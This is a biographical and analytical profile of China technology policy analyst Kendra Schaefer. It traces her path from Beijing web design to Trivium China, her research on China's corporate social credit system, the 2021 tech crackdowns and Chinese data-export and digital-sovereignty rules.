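# Kendra Schaefer, technology policy analyst at Trivium China

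## From web development in Beijing to policy research, 2002 to 2018

Kendra Schaefer is a technology policy analyst who specialises in China. She leads the work on technology rules as a partner at Trivium China, a research and advisory firm that tracks Chinese government policy for companies, investors and governments. The Hinrich Foundation's profile *Kendra Schaefer* lists among her subjects Chinese tech regulation, state data projects and the technology behind the social credit system, a set of policies that pool government compliance records on companies and people. Chinese agencies publish a great deal on these subjects, mostly in Chinese. Schaefer described her "weird superpower", in a podcast interview for Georgetown University, as reading the originals and explaining them to people who can't.

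Schaefer came to policy research from web design, and she gives the fullest account of that move in the same interview. The recording is undated, but she says that China's main internet regulator took its settled form in 2014, ten years earlier, which places the interview in 2024. She was 41 by then and had gone to China at 19, which is consistent with the 2002 arrival date in her professional biographies.

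### The web studio and its clients' questions

Schaefer had been coding since her teens, when, as she remembers it, no adult around her thought of it as a job. In Beijing she enrolled in college to study Mandarin and built websites on the side. The timing was good, because foreign companies were arriving and needed websites that worked for Chinese users. *License to Blog*, law student Trina Kissel's paper on Chinese internet regulation, reports that a 1998 study had predicted 16 million Chinese internet users by 2005, and that there were 111 million by the end of that year. Schaefer started a small web development studio whose clients ranged from small firms to multinationals. She doesn't give the studio's name or the year it opened.

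Then, in the mid-2000s, she says, the firewall "started to come down", meaning that access to foreign sites became more restricted. The Great Firewall is the nickname for the filtering that Chinese authorities run between the domestic internet and the rest of the world. The filters use several methods at once. They can return a false address when a browser looks up a banned site, block the server's numerical address, scan web addresses and traffic for forbidden terms, or break a connection halfway through. In each case, a user in Beijing sees only a page that won't load.

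For a foreign company, the lack of explanation is as much of a problem as the blocking. The law firm O'Melveny warns that a foreign site with no sensitive content can still become inaccessible in China, temporarily or permanently, and the owner may never learn why. The site may rely on Google's resources or contain a word on the filter's unpublished list. A company can avoid some of these problems by moving its site to a server inside China, where pages load faster and more reliably, but then the full Chinese licensing regime applies.

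The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) runs the website part of that regime. Schaefer describes MIIT as a body of engineers that regulates hardware and networks. Rules dating back to September 2000 require every website operating inside China under its own domain name to have an ICP ("internet content provider") registration number, and require the owner to display it on the home page. Cloudflare, an American company that delivers and protects websites, still tells customers that the authorities can close a site that doesn't have one.

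The other agency that matters for her later work, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), didn't yet exist when her clients began asking what the rules were. The government set it up in 2011 and reorganised it in 2014. Schaefer calls it an offshoot of the propaganda department. Judging by its early policies, she thinks officials saw the internet as a giant digital newspaper and so put the people who already censored the news in charge of it. Data security came later and was much more technical. In her view, the CAC struggled to write good rules for it but has improved, and she adds that no regulator anywhere has done this well.

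She admits that when she first got to China, she imagined censorship as a million officials in a windowless office reading posts all day. She now describes something closer to subcontracting. The CAC presses the big platforms to censor posts, and the platforms hire their own censors, build automatic filters, and work from keyword lists that come partly from the CAC and partly from their own guesses. When a platform lets too much through, the CAC disciplines it.

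Schaefer's clients wanted advice on how to operate under these rules. She began working with a couple of policy researchers, some of them friends, and people started asking her for reports, which required her to study the law. She says the material fascinated her at once and that her move into policy was slow and accidental.

Schaefer gives no date for her move from web development to policy research, and it may have been gradual. According to her undated author profile on Envato Tuts+, a tutorial site for designers and developers, she ran a digital services agency in Beijing that sold technical support, user research and regulatory consulting to multinationals, and she still took occasional coding jobs. So for some years her small business sold both design and regulatory services, quite possibly to the same customers.

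The size of that business is hard to judge. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce speaker biography says she has consulted on over 150 digital projects and began as a "pixel-pusher", building interfaces for foreign firms entering the Chinese market. The Hinrich Foundation gives the same figure in nearly the same words. Both texts appear to be copied from one biography that Schaefer or her employer supplied, so they count as a single source. The figure covers no stated period, and a "project" could mean an afternoon's advice or a year's work. It does suggest long practice with many different clients, which fits what else is known about her.

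### Fonts, phones and light apps

Her work as an interface specialist is easier to see in her published writing. She had her own site about Chinese user interfaces, The Pixellary, and wrote for design and technology outlets. Her most widely circulated piece may be a June 2012 technical guide to Chinese fonts for web pages.

It deals with a problem caused by the size of Chinese fonts. An English font is a small file that a website can send to the reader along with the page. A Chinese font has thousands of characters and runs to several megabytes, so designers usually have to rely on fonts already on the reader's computer. Windows and Mac machines come with different fonts, so the designer lists several in order of preference, and the browser uses the first one available.

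88 Bar's *Kendra Schaefer's Field Guide to Implementing Chinese Fonts in CSS* summarises her rules as listing English fonts first and giving each Chinese font's name in both Chinese characters and Latin letters. English fonts go first because Chinese fonts contain their own Latin letters, which are often ugly, and the browser will use those letters for English words if a Chinese font heads the list.

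Other developers drew on Schaefer's guide. Piper Haywood, who built a bilingual website for an art archive, pointed to it for the order and naming of fonts. In *Chinese web font research*, Haywood also ruled out Google Fonts and Typekit, two online font services, because the Great Firewall could interfere with them. A Chinese developer's July 2014 blog post on best practice for Chinese web fonts, which Alibaba Cloud hosts in machine translation, names Schaefer's guide as its main reference.

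Her longest surviving piece from these years, *On China's Bleeding Edge* (Schaefer, 2015), is about behaviour more than code. She wrote it for *Smashing Magazine*, a web design publication, to tell its Western readers what they had wrong about the Chinese internet. She starts with her own mistake of asking Saber Zou, creative head of a Beijing design studio, how China was getting on with responsive design, which makes one website adapt to any screen. He told her the question didn't really apply, because most of his clients wanted separate sites for separate devices and many Chinese companies were skipping the desktop altogether.

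Instead, they built "light apps", which were small, often animated sites for phones, usually with one message. Users would flick through one once, pass it on to friends and never open it again. Companies used them to present financial results, recruit staff or promote a film. Some stopped working on a desktop computer after the first screen because the next step needed a swipe. Most were built to run inside WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, which had 438 million of China's 527 million mobile internet users at the time. People opened them by scanning a QR code, a square barcode that Western designers had largely given up on. Schaefer counted five QR codes on the desktop home page of the payment service Alipay.

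Schaefer is good at following one user through one transaction. In one example, staff at a Beijing barbecue chain ask a first-time diner to scan the code on the menu and follow the restaurant's WeChat account before ordering. A light app issues a membership card, the waiter checks it and applies a discount, and the bill then arrives as a message. Thomas Graziani, whose firm built WeChat services for foreign companies, told her that an account owner, such as the restaurant, could see seven pieces of information about each follower, including gender and city.

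Schaefer acknowledges that her evidence is mostly anecdotal, but argues that anecdotes show the phone's place in Chinese life better than the available statistics. Some of her informants also made their living from the trend they were describing. The article's forecast that desktop sites were becoming optional therefore deserves some caution, but its description of how people in Beijing logged in, paid and ate dinner in early 2015 is detailed and draws on her own experience. Schaefer bluntly advised foreign firms, "Do China right or don't bother," and she did not think translating a desktop site into Mandarin was enough.

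Schaefer, who later became a technology policy analyst, told designers that a Chinese mobile number mattered nearly as much as a social security number in the United States. Most websites used it as the login, and anyone who lost the number might lose their shopping accounts and digital wallet. She said people therefore took care to link the number to their state identity card, to protect themselves against identity theft and make it easy to recover a lost SIM card.

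In the Georgetown interview nine years later, she described the same arrangement as a legal requirement. The state requires real-name registration, and platforms have to check it. The phone number ties an account to a person, so officials can trace a post to whoever wrote it. In 2015, as a user researcher, she had described the behaviour correctly but left out the rule that went with it.

### What a designer could bring to regulation

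Envato Tuts+'s *Chinese ICP Licensing*, a guide to website licences from about early 2015, combines web development and policy research. Schaefer probably wrote it, judging by the subject, the outlet and the joking tone, but her authorship is unconfirmed. The writer translated MIIT's own flowchart of the licensing procedure and checked it against what applicants reported on the user forums of Aliyun, Alibaba's hosting business.

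The owner first buys a domain name and server space from a Chinese provider, which keeps the server locked. The owner then fills in a long form, uploads identity papers and supplies a photograph taken at an approved location or against an official backdrop that Aliyun sends by post. The hosting company checks the file and forwards it to MIIT's provincial branch, so the applicant never deals with the ministry. If the branch approves, the host unlocks the server. The writer estimates that this usually takes four weeks at most, based partly on Aliyun's policy of refunding up to 30 days of unused hosting.

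The guide also covers differences between the rules and how they were applied. Companies that take payments online need a separate commercial licence. A joint venture is officially eligible if foreigners own less than half of it, but local agencies reported that companies with any foreign money rarely got one. Provinces also had their own requirements. Liaoning, for example, required applicants to be photographed in seasonally appropriate clothing.

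If Schaefer did write this, it is effectively policy research already, with an official document in Chinese, a translation, and a check of the text against practice. Even without it, we can reasonably guess at what her training gave her, though these are only guesses, since she herself attributes the move to luck and curiosity. A developer knows where in a product a rule takes effect, such as at the login screen or when the host hands over the server. When Georgetown's interviewer asked about the state's tools of control, Schaefer went through the companies a website owner has to deal with, starting with the platforms and then the hosting and internet providers. She went straight from the website licence to newer licences for blockchain networks and algorithms, which she treated as later versions of the same tool. Someone who has had to launch websites in China might see it this way, whereas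 a lawyer might have started with the statutes.

Schaefer seems to have learned from the policy analysts she worked with how to weigh one Chinese legal text against another and how to tell a binding rule from a statement of intent, skills that design work doesn't teach.

### Joining Trivium

Her first known post at Trivium China was Creative Tech Director, the title given on *All Articles By Kendra Schaefer*, an undated author page on the technology news site The Next Web. The page describes Trivium as a political, economic and technology analysis shop. Nobody seems to have published the year she joined, but it can't have been before 2017, when Trey McArver co-founded the firm, according to *Trey McArver*, a speaker biography from the British business group CBBC.

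The same page at The Next Web describes her as "lurking around the Beijing tech scene since 2004", while her other biographies count from 2002. The dates may both be right, since she arrived as a language student and could plausibly have taken two years to enter the industry, though she hasn't said so explicitly.

Schaefer still wrote about interfaces for The Pixellary after she joined Trivium, according to the page. By the time of her later biography at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, she was a partner. That biography lists her as the head of two Trivium projects, one on how people in China's emerging markets use digital products and one that tracked the social credit system.

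## The social credit studies, 2019 to 2020

Schaefer took up social credit because the foreign coverage didn't match anything she saw around her. She told Georgetown University that she was sitting in her Beijing office when she realised she had never heard anyone there say "social credit score". In the articles she was reading, which described something like the television series *Black Mirror*, citizens who failed to praise Xi Jinping lost points and then school places. Creemers (2020), a Leiden University researcher writing for the consultancy Gavekal Dragonomics, summarised the same popular story, in which a central computer system sifts data on the movements, purchases and messages of 900 million internet users, much of it taken from private apps.

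Schaefer searched and found thousands of public documents about the project, which many people had also assumed was secret. She says officials were proud of the system and saw no reason to hide it. Her team spent about a year on the study that followed.

### The explainers of 2019

*China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems—So Far* (Creemers, 2018) corrected the story before Schaefer did. It drew on primary sources and described a collection of central and local initiatives, some state-run and some private. Trivium's explainer, *Understanding China's Social Credit System*, came out in 2019, no later than 21 October. *Social credit* (2019), published that day by the editor of TechNode, an English-language site on Chinese technology, borrowed the explainer's list of violations that companies should watch for.

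Schaefer's TechNode article *The apps using social credit in China* (2019) compares the social credit system to "a massive national API", a channel through which one program requests data from another. The central government keeps the records, and agencies, cities, banks and app developers use them to make their own judgements. As of September 2019, she wrote, the central government hadn't given any citizen a score. Some cities had, each on its own scale. Suzhou's ran from 0 to 200 and Hangzhou's from 0 to 1,000.

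The city scores turned out to be fairly mundane. Xiamen reported that 2.25 million people, about half its population, had enrolled in its Egret Points scheme, but only 210,059 had registered on the app by 2019. People with high scores got deposit-free bike hire, cheaper parking and free library loans. Schaefer also reviewed an app that rated vendors at the wholesale market in Yiwu with letter grades, stars and points all at once. She thought so many ratings made the grades meaningless.

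One of her examples is Chengxin Chunyun, an app for the Spring Festival travel rush that let passengers upload photographs of people who smoked on trains or fought on planes. Once someone had investigated and verified a report, it went into the offender's file. Schaefer found no figures on how often this happened, but it meant that ordinary passengers could add to the files. Her later summary for Georgetown does not mention this and describes the files as records the government already had.

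TechNode's editor, John Artman, had so many questions about the article that he and his co-host, Matthew Brennan, invited Schaefer onto their podcast. In the episode, *China Tech Talk 86* (31 October 2019), they asked her what the social credit system was for, how far along it was and how it applied to companies. Its application to companies became the subject of her next, much larger study.

### The report for Congress's China commission

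The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, asked Trivium to study the corporate side of the system. Schaefer (2020), the lead author, set out in *China's Corporate Social Credit System* to describe what the system did and didn't do. The report is dated 16 November 2020, and the Commission posted it on 8 December with a disclaimer that posting didn't imply endorsement.

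Her team used several thousand Chinese primary sources, including technical manuals, data catalogues and government procurement documents. The technical material matters because officials liked to talk about big data and artificial intelligence in speeches, while a data catalogue shows which records agencies have to submit and a procurement notice shows what sort of machine a city is buying.

In a 2016 catalogue, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that runs the social credit system, listed 400 kinds of record to be collected. About three quarters of those on companies were open to the public. Technical documents from 2019 sort the records into 19 categories. Seventeen of these, such as tax payments, licences and inspection results, existed before the system did, and only the blacklist and redlist records were new. Schaefer found no channel for adding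 face-recognition video, social media posts or shopping histories to the files, and concluded that the files couldn't include them.

This method is a good way to find out what a database can hold, but not what officials do with other databases. Schaefer acknowledges this limit. The government network underneath the credit platform served 149 departments, and she notes that policymakers might one day add more of its records to the files.

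### From a 1999 treatise to a blacklist

In the late 1990s Premier Zhu Rongji asked a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences what to do about fraud, counterfeits and broken contracts. The team published its answer, *The National Credit Management System*, in 1999. The paper started from the weakness of the courts. Few cases led to prosecution, and even when they did, judgments were hard to enforce. It proposed using "the tools of the market to punish economic dishonesty" instead.

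They took the idea from American credit reporting, in which a missed credit card payment can raise the cost of a mortgage. In their version, a company that broke one regulator's rules would face consequences in its dealings with other regulators. The Chinese word for "credit" also covers keeping promises and obeying rules, and Schaefer thinks "trustworthiness" may be a better translation.

The State Council, China's cabinet, formally launched the system in June 2014 with a plan that ran to 2020. By then it had grown to include the conduct of citizens, courts and local governments. Schaefer's report covers only companies, which she considers the system's main target.

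The state keeps a corporate social credit file on each company under a single identity number. At least 44 state agencies and their local branches contribute records. Schaefer told Georgetown that the environmental regulator knows whether a company has dumped toxic waste, the tax office knows whether it pays its taxes, and the courts know who is suing it, but they did not previously see each other's records. The file puts these records "in a pile". Anyone can read much of the file on a website called Credit China.

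The penalties come from the lists. In November 2019 there were 40 national blacklists and eight redlists, each controlled by one agency. For each list, the agencies sign a memorandum that sets out how each will treat the companies on it. The agriculture ministry's blacklist carried 25 sanctions from various agencies, while the transport ministry's redlist for construction firms carried 63 benefits, including faster approvals and fewer inspections.

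Suppose that an invented dumpling maker, Lucky Lake Foods, owes RMB 120,000 in tax.

1. **The violation.** The tax authority grades companies on a scale that starts at 100 points. Arrears of RMB 50,000 or more cost 11 points, enough to drop Lucky Lake from an A to a B. Arrears above RMB 100,000 are also grounds for blacklisting.
2. **The notice.** Under draft rules from July 2020, officials have to give Lucky Lake the reason and the legal basis before they list it, and let it object. They should generally take the decision at county level or above, and the province reviews it.
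3. **The listing.** The blacklist record goes into Lucky Lake's file and onto Credit China. Its tax grade will probably fall to the bottom.
4. **The joint penalties.** Other agencies now act on the tax office's decision. Lucky Lake may lose access to government contracts, subsidies and the bond market. The Congressional Research Service's *China’s Corporate Social Credit System* (2020), a briefing for members of Congress, also mentions customs penalties and more frequent audits for tax offenders. The managers responsible may be unable to buy plane or high-speed rail tickets.
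5. **The repair.** Lucky Lake pays what it owes and waits out a minimum period, which varies from list to list and is usually at least three to six months. It then applies to the tax office, which calls in the company's legal representative to promise that it won't happen again, checks the evidence, decides within five days and publishes the result.

This assumes that officials see the debt as ordinary arrears. The NDRC counts tax evasion among the "particularly serious" offences, for which a company may lose its business licence and be unable to restore its credit.

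The system was also messier in practice than its rules suggested. Two American multinationals told Schaefer's team that their headquarters learned of a branch's blacklisting only after the deadline for objections. Some companies complained that officials ignored their requests for removal. Others reportedly got off a list by paying a small fee for a credit course and taking a short exam.

Schaefer's real example is far harsher. In 2014 a television station reported that the Shanghai subsidiary of OSI, an American food group that supplied McDonald's and KFC, was using expired meat. A court convicted the firm in 2016. Regulators then revoked its production licences and blacklisted the firm for two years and three of its managers for five. It appears to have stopped operating. It reportedly lost RMB 6 billion in the year after the scandal. Schaefer says nobody knows how much of that came from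 social credit penalties, and the blacklist may have made little difference given the criminal conviction and national scandal.

### Scores, automation and foreign firms

Schaefer found that scoring isn't the system's main purpose, even though regulators, trade associations and rating agencies all issued scores. In September 2019 the NDRC announced that it had graded 33 million companies as excellent, good, fair or poor. Schaefer argues that a company's grade is low because it's on a blacklist, not the other way around. The NDRC's grade then mainly helps local regulators decide how closely to watch the company.

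She is convincing on the mechanics, but the NDRC had graded most of China's companies by a formula it didn't publish, and the companies couldn't look up their grades. That is closer to the popular picture than her advice not to think of the system as "a grading mechanism" suggests.

Inspectors and civil servants still entered social credit records by hand. In one industrial zone in Changshu, regulators monitored emissions and power use in real time and sent inspectors when the readings looked wrong, but a person had to decide on any penalty. Schaefer knew of no case in which a machine had issued one.

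Her team also compared ten agencies' databases with the central files. Credit China had 89 percent of the blacklist records from the customs and tax authorities, about 25 percent of the transport ministry's, 20 percent of MIIT's and none from the housing ministry. This may be the report's most useful original work, since it measures what the system did against what officials said it would do.

Schaefer found no policy text that explicitly disfavoured foreign firms. In November 2019 the commerce ministry proposed a separate blacklist for foreign investors, but it left the idea out of the final rules. To look for bias in practice, her team checked the files of 51 American multinationals and found 44 on the redlist for good taxpayers. Google and FedEx were among them, despite their political disputes with China. The Supreme People's Court's blacklist for defying judgments included 1,391 state-owned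 enterprises. In a survey by the American Chamber of Commerce in China, 42 percent of member companies saw the system as a positive development and 8 percent saw it as a negative one.

These checks rule out little more than crude discrimination. A company gets onto the tax redlist by paying in full for two years and staying off every blacklist, which large American firms with compliance departments should be able to do. A proper test would compare how regulators treat foreign and Chinese companies that commit similar violations, and Schaefer reports no such comparison. Her team also spoke to executives at about 60 foreign businesses and heard no complaints of systematic unfairness. Some executives may have been cautious, since Schaefer notes that challenging a Chinese regulator can carry political risk.

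### The risks and the advice to Congress

Schaefer expected any abuse to come from people, because people still made the decisions. Inspectors had wide discretion, and most blacklists had a clause covering any other circumstances the agency chose. A biased official could always fine an American company, but under social credit other agencies would see the fine too, so the same bias would do more damage.

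Sanctions on a company could also apply to senior staff who had nothing to do with the violation, possibly including executives outside China. Companies could be penalised for their senior employees' violations too, although no written rule provided for this. Organisers of a large trade fair restricted one American company's participation because senior employees were on a blacklist for unrelated violations.

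Schaefer thought the larger and more immediate danger was the pooling of government data, of which social credit was one part. If the pooling worked, Chinese agencies could make better predictions and enforce rules more efficiently, and other governments might copy them. She also said China might use the data to build a rival to the American credit rating agencies, but admitted that the practicalities were speculative. An earlier Chinese-Russian rating venture had shown no significant activity since 2016.

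Her six recommendations follow these priorities. Only the first would directly protect American companies, by giving them a channel at the Commerce Department to report unfair treatment. The second is for Congress to commission a study of China's whole data-sharing effort. The next three are mostly about America's own handling of data: a federal privacy law, a protected setting where agencies could experiment with sharing records, and a more active State Department role in talks on global rules for regulatory technology. The last is for the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine China's approach to credit ratings and advise on whether American firms should disclose related partnerships with Chinese firms.

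The list is unusual for a report on Chinese blacklists. Schaefer evidently believed that the United States needed its own working alternative, and she told Georgetown that the lack of a federal privacy law was one of her "biggest pet peeves".

### A louder summary

*China’s Corporate Social Credit System* (2020), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's summary posted with the report, called the system "a new source of risk to foreign companies" that could magnify arbitrary enforcement. Schaefer had made much the same point about bias, but the summary leaves out her finding that there was no evidence of unfair use so far. The Commission also added its own view that the system created "considerable market access risk", especially because Chinese firms and trade associations helped collect data and enforce blacklists.

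Schaefer's own evidence supports that addition. In 2018 the NDRC invited a pharmaceutical industry association to run blacklists in its sector. A foreign drug maker could reasonably worry about a blacklist that its Chinese competitors help manage.

Barrett (2020), in *Blacklist vs. ‘redlist’*, compared the two texts for *Fortune* two days after the Commission posted them. He judged the report "arguably more conservative" than the summary and thought Trivium seemed to play down the worst case. The old story persisted in his article, which said that China already ran a "social credit score" system for individuals and credited Trivium with saying that the full system might not be online until 2023. Schaefer had written that the system had no launch date. Her 2023 date was for all the provinces to have issued their regulations.

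The European Chamber of Commerce in China had warned about the system earlier, in August 2019, when its president, Jörg Wuttke, said it "could spell life or death for individual companies". Yet TechNode described the Chamber's report as guardedly optimistic, because European firms tended to be better at compliance than their Chinese rivals. The Chamber was mostly worried about the work involved, since a typical multinational faced around 30 separate ratings. Little of this conflicts with Schaefer's views.

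The Congressional Research Service worried more about politics, though it used Trivium's tracking project as a source for its table of ratings. It noted that in 2018 China's aviation regulator had told foreign airlines to change how their websites described Taiwan or have the refusal recorded against them. It also pointed to a planned list of "heavily distrusted" companies, with criteria so vague that they could include firms such as FedEx, which had been in a dispute with Huawei. Schaefer had found FedEx on the tax redlist, but a company that pays its taxes can still be in political trouble.

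She argued that the airline dispute was really about China's rules on Taiwan, which existed before social credit. This is true but incomplete, because a threat that reaches 44 airlines' websites outside China is more than routine enforcement. She also conceded that companies might censor themselves to stay off a list.

### How the findings held up

*China's Social Credit System in 2021*, by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, is the best later check on Schaefer's findings. MERICS built its own database of 1,456 national and provincial documents and added about 1,000 from cities. It reached most of the same conclusions: there would be no unified score for individuals, the main targets were companies, and the system was the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring programmes. Some model cities were still uploading spreadsheets. But MERICS cites Schaefer's report for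 the gaps in the central files, so that figure still comes from her team's count.

Official policy also moved closer to her findings. The central authorities banned punishments for low city scores. In January 2021 China revised its law on administrative penalties, and MERICS reads the new text as requiring people to evaluate evidence that machines collect. A first draft of a national social credit law had gone out for internal review a month earlier, but MERICS expected standardising the system to take years. MERICS last updated its account in May 2022, so it can be used to check her findings over only about 18 months. The later Leiden dissertation *Trust is good, control is better* likewise describes varied local schemes and competing bureaucratic interests rather than one centralised system.

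MERICS agrees that the system's rules cover foreign firms on equal terms, but it is still unclear whether officials treat those firms equally.

Later evidence fits less well with Schaefer's view that "trustworthiness" was a legal rather than a political idea. MERICS reports that officials in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools with a compulsory Mandarin curriculum. The city of Anqing blacklisted someone for posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid patient. Schaefer knew of similar episodes, including one in which a Zhejiang official proposed penalising people who changed jobs too often, then dropped the idea after a public outcry. She treated this as a local misreading that Beijing was trying to stop. MERICS puts more of the blame on the system itself, because it gives local officials so much discretion.

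The system's vagueness may be useful to the government, since people who aren't sure what counts against them tend to be careful. Schaefer discussed the system with the Yale legal scholar Jeremy Daum in a conversation that became Asia Society's "The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!" Daum agreed with her that the data was mostly ordinary administrative records, with no sign of a link to surveillance. But he conceded that the part of the system concerned with citizens' "integrity" was loosely defined, and Asia Society's summary raises the possibility that this is intentional.

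By 2024 Schaefer was describing social credit more simply, telling Georgetown that it "doesn't bleed over into internet governance". But her 2020 report discusses a draft CAC rule that would blacklist internet companies for spreading information that "severely disrupts the order of cyberspace communications". The rule was still a draft in July 2020, but it shows that the internet regulator had at least planned to use the system.

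Schaefer's main worry had hardly changed. She said that combining separate government records makes them more powerful, however officials use them now. She imagined a judge giving someone a heavier fine because an AI model predicted that the person would default on child support. She said there was no evidence of anything like this yet, but it could "absolutely happen later".

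## Leading technology policy research at Trivium China, 2021 to 2024

Trivium China sells long studies like the social credit report, but its most popular subscription is a short daily email on Chinese policy. By 2021, Schaefer was running the firm's research on technology rules.

### The firm and its customers

Trivium China, which started in 2017, lists Trey McArver, Andrew Polk and Ether Yin as its co-founders. Its blog post *A new day, a new platform*, from about 2024, describes the early firm as "more of a social club for China analysts than a business", in which a couple of people in a tiny office wrote a free newsletter that nobody read. Seven years later the firm had 30 analysts. Trivium China puts its team at 40 on an undated services page.

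Two of the founders had already sold research to investors. McArver ran China research at TS Lombard and, according to CBBC, advised asset managers and hedge funds there. Polk had a similar background at Medley Global Advisors, according to ChinaFile's *Andrew Polk*.

Investors are still among Trivium's main customers. Sinica Podcast's *Introducing the Trivium China Podcast*, which announced that Sinica would carry the firm's weekly show, describes Trivium's clients as multinational companies and institutional investors and lists offices in Washington, London, Shanghai and Beijing. The firm's supply chain service also advises government agencies, along with manufacturers, mining companies and investors, according to *Cory Combs* (2025), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's biography of a Trivium associate director. The Commission had ordered the 2020 social credit study.

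Trivium China's daily brief, One Thing from Beijing, its weekly email on climate policy and its podcast are free. An undated price list in the firm's *Trivium Subscriptions* lists Neopol, the general daily email, from $18 a month for individuals. A team of five could pay $1,345 a year for a version with monthly deep dives, online talks and the chance to question analysts. The firm also sells separate services on markets, finance and technology, though the technology service is now only for organisations. At the higher end, it sells custom research, personal briefings and a retainer that keeps an analyst on call.

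### From government document to client brief

Trivium China says its analysts go through hundreds of sources every weekday, from national policy documents and state think-tank reports to informal comments by obscure but influential advisers. For each client, they pick out the developments that might affect its business, work out the likely effects and write them up in a regular report. The specialist teams also pass their biggest stories to Neopol, so the same document can lead to both a paragraph for general readers and a long briefing for one company.

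Suppose the CAC publishes new rules on sending customer data abroad, and one of Trivium's clients is a cosmetics chain whose head office in Paris wants the records of its loyalty programme members. An analyst compares the Chinese text with the old rules, looking in particular for how many people's records the chain can send before it needs permission. A mining company might never hear about the new rules, while an investor might want to know which listed companies they help.

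The firm also tries to anticipate policies before official documents are published. Its analysts collect public remarks by officials, legal scholars and scientists while a policy is being debated, and they follow local trials that may later become national rules. They use only public material, which matters to investors because trading on inside information can be illegal. They use software to gather documents but leave the interpretation to people. This account comes from the firm's own marketing, which doesn't include a count of how often its early warnings proved right.

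### Schaefer's posts

In 2021 the magazine of the American Chamber of Commerce in China listed her as Partner and Head of Tech Policy Research. She led the firm's technology advisory practice and co-led its social credit project. Her U.S. Chamber of Commerce biography, apparently from 2022, also lists the title of director of technology policy research and her two projects, Trivium User Behavior and Social Credit Watch. In July and August 2023 Trivium China posted two videos in which she and her colleague Tom Nunlist discussed the fortnight's technology news, including mineral export controls, rules for AI-generated content and a plan for parental controls on phones.

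She was also chief editor of Tech Blips, a paid daily brief on what the Chinese government was doing in technology, according to an undated Hinrich Foundation profile. Georgetown University mentioned in 2024 that she was a nonresident fellow at the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), an American research institute. It isn't clear when she started either role. Georgetown still listed user behaviour, her earlier field, among her subjects at the time.

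### Four crackdowns in 2021

In 2021 Chinese regulators went after Alibaba, Tencent and the ride-hailing company Didi, and banned much of the private tutoring business. Schaefer saw several campaigns running at once, under different regulators with different aims, while many foreign observers saw one campaign against technology companies. She gave this view in an interview with AmCham China (2021), which the magazine's Mark Dreyer wrote up as an article.

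| Campaign | Main concern | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial technology | Unscrupulous lending and financial risk | People's Bank of China |
| Competition | Illegal mergers and misuse of algorithms | State Administration for Market Regulation |
| Overseas listings | Legal structures that let foreigners invest in restricted sectors | China Securities Regulatory Commission |
| Data and networks | Compliance with new data laws | CAC and MIIT |

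She treated the tutoring ban separately, as a response to parents' complaints about the cost of tutoring and to the government's worry about an ageing population. She doubted that the ban would produce a baby boom, because the pressure on children came from the college entrance exam and the shortage of top universities, and the government had changed neither.

By Schaefer's account, most of the four campaigns had been building for five to 15 years, and data regulation for two decades. The change was that leaders now agreed on what they wanted from the industry. "China didn't want a Silicon Valley," she said. Under the slogan "common prosperity", companies were supposed to serve national development as well as their investors. Didi had gone overseas to sell shares before bringing its rides into line with local rules. Only about 60 percent of them complied, she said.

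This was useful to a company wondering whether it was next, since it could watch its own regulator instead of guessing at the mood in Beijing. But if China's leaders had "finally coalesced political will" around one idea of a socialist technology sector, as she also argues, foreigners weren't so wrong to see a single campaign. Perhaps the leadership allowed several regulators to act at about the same time, and each then pursued its own old plans. That would fit everything she describes, though she doesn't say this.

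Schaefer expected data rules to tighten most over the next five to ten years. She said China took "an economic view on data", weighing the risk of trading it against the benefit. State secrets and identity numbers are risky to trade and add little to the economy, whereas carbon emissions data is fairly safe and useful. Hard cases, such as records of what people buy, fall in between. This is her interpretation of the policy, and the legal categories differ. Nunlist describes personal information as one branch of the system, with all other data sorted separately into general, important and core categories.

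Her forecast has been fairly accurate so far, though the rules haven't tightened steadily. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, describes partial relief for companies in 2024, followed by tougher penalties. Changes to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 allow fines of up to RMB 10 million for severe violations. In September 2025, the authorities penalised Dior for sending personal information to its French parent company without approval.

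### What Beijing means by digital sovereignty

In the 2024 Georgetown University interview, Schaefer explained the thinking behind these rules. She defines digital sovereignty as the idea that a state has the right to control the internet within its own borders. She accepts two common objections, that Beijing uses the idea to justify censorship and surveillance, and that it breaks up a global network. Leaving censorship aside, she asks whether governments may regulate the internet at home and answers "maybe yes", because they all already do. She concedes that this is a generous reading of Beijing's position, which it is, because censorship is one of the main things Beijing uses the idea to defend.

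She finds three principles in the Chinese rules. One is that the internet isn't "a place beyond the law". Anyone who needs permission to print a newspaper also needs permission to publish news online.

Schaefer derives the ban on anonymity from this. If people answer for what they do offline, officials need to know who they are online, so they require real-name registration. That step is less natural than it sounds, because people don't have to show identity cards before criticizing the government in private. Real-name rules therefore make online speech easier to trace than much ordinary conversation. Schaefer adds that the system is "a sieve" in practice and that people still find ways around it.

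The last principle concerns privacy. She says Westerners expect the law to protect their data from governments, hackers and marketers, while in China the government and the citizen together protect it from hackers and marketers. She thinks it's wrong to say that China has no concept of privacy, because the state does impose privacy rules on companies, but she says "the government gets a pass."

Cory agrees about the exemption but judges it much more harshly. Companies must classify and protect their data and ask permission to move it, while no independent court can review the state's own access and no rule requires officials to disclose that access. He sees this imbalance as the purpose of the system. Schaefer calls China's habit of putting the group before the individual "extremely problematic" in practice, but she also thinks anonymous speech has helped make online debate in America toxic.

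### Pressure on companies, and the case of data exports

Schaefer says a government can apply such principles to so many people by having platforms censor on its behalf. Almost everyone in China uses the same two to five platforms, she says, so regulators need to pressure only a few companies. They can also apply pressure through licensing, using hosting and internet providers.

When her interviewer, Eleanor Albert, remarked that platforms have to guess where the limits are, Schaefer said the same thing was happening with data exports. Under rules from 2022, a company needed a security assessment from the CAC to send abroad personal information on more than 100,000 people. Officials thought they had been specific, she said, but companies found the guidelines impossible to follow, and "everybody's just been guessing". Foreign companies complained, and the CAC issued new rules on 22 March 2024.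 Schaefer said this happened "a couple weeks ago", so the interview took place around early April.

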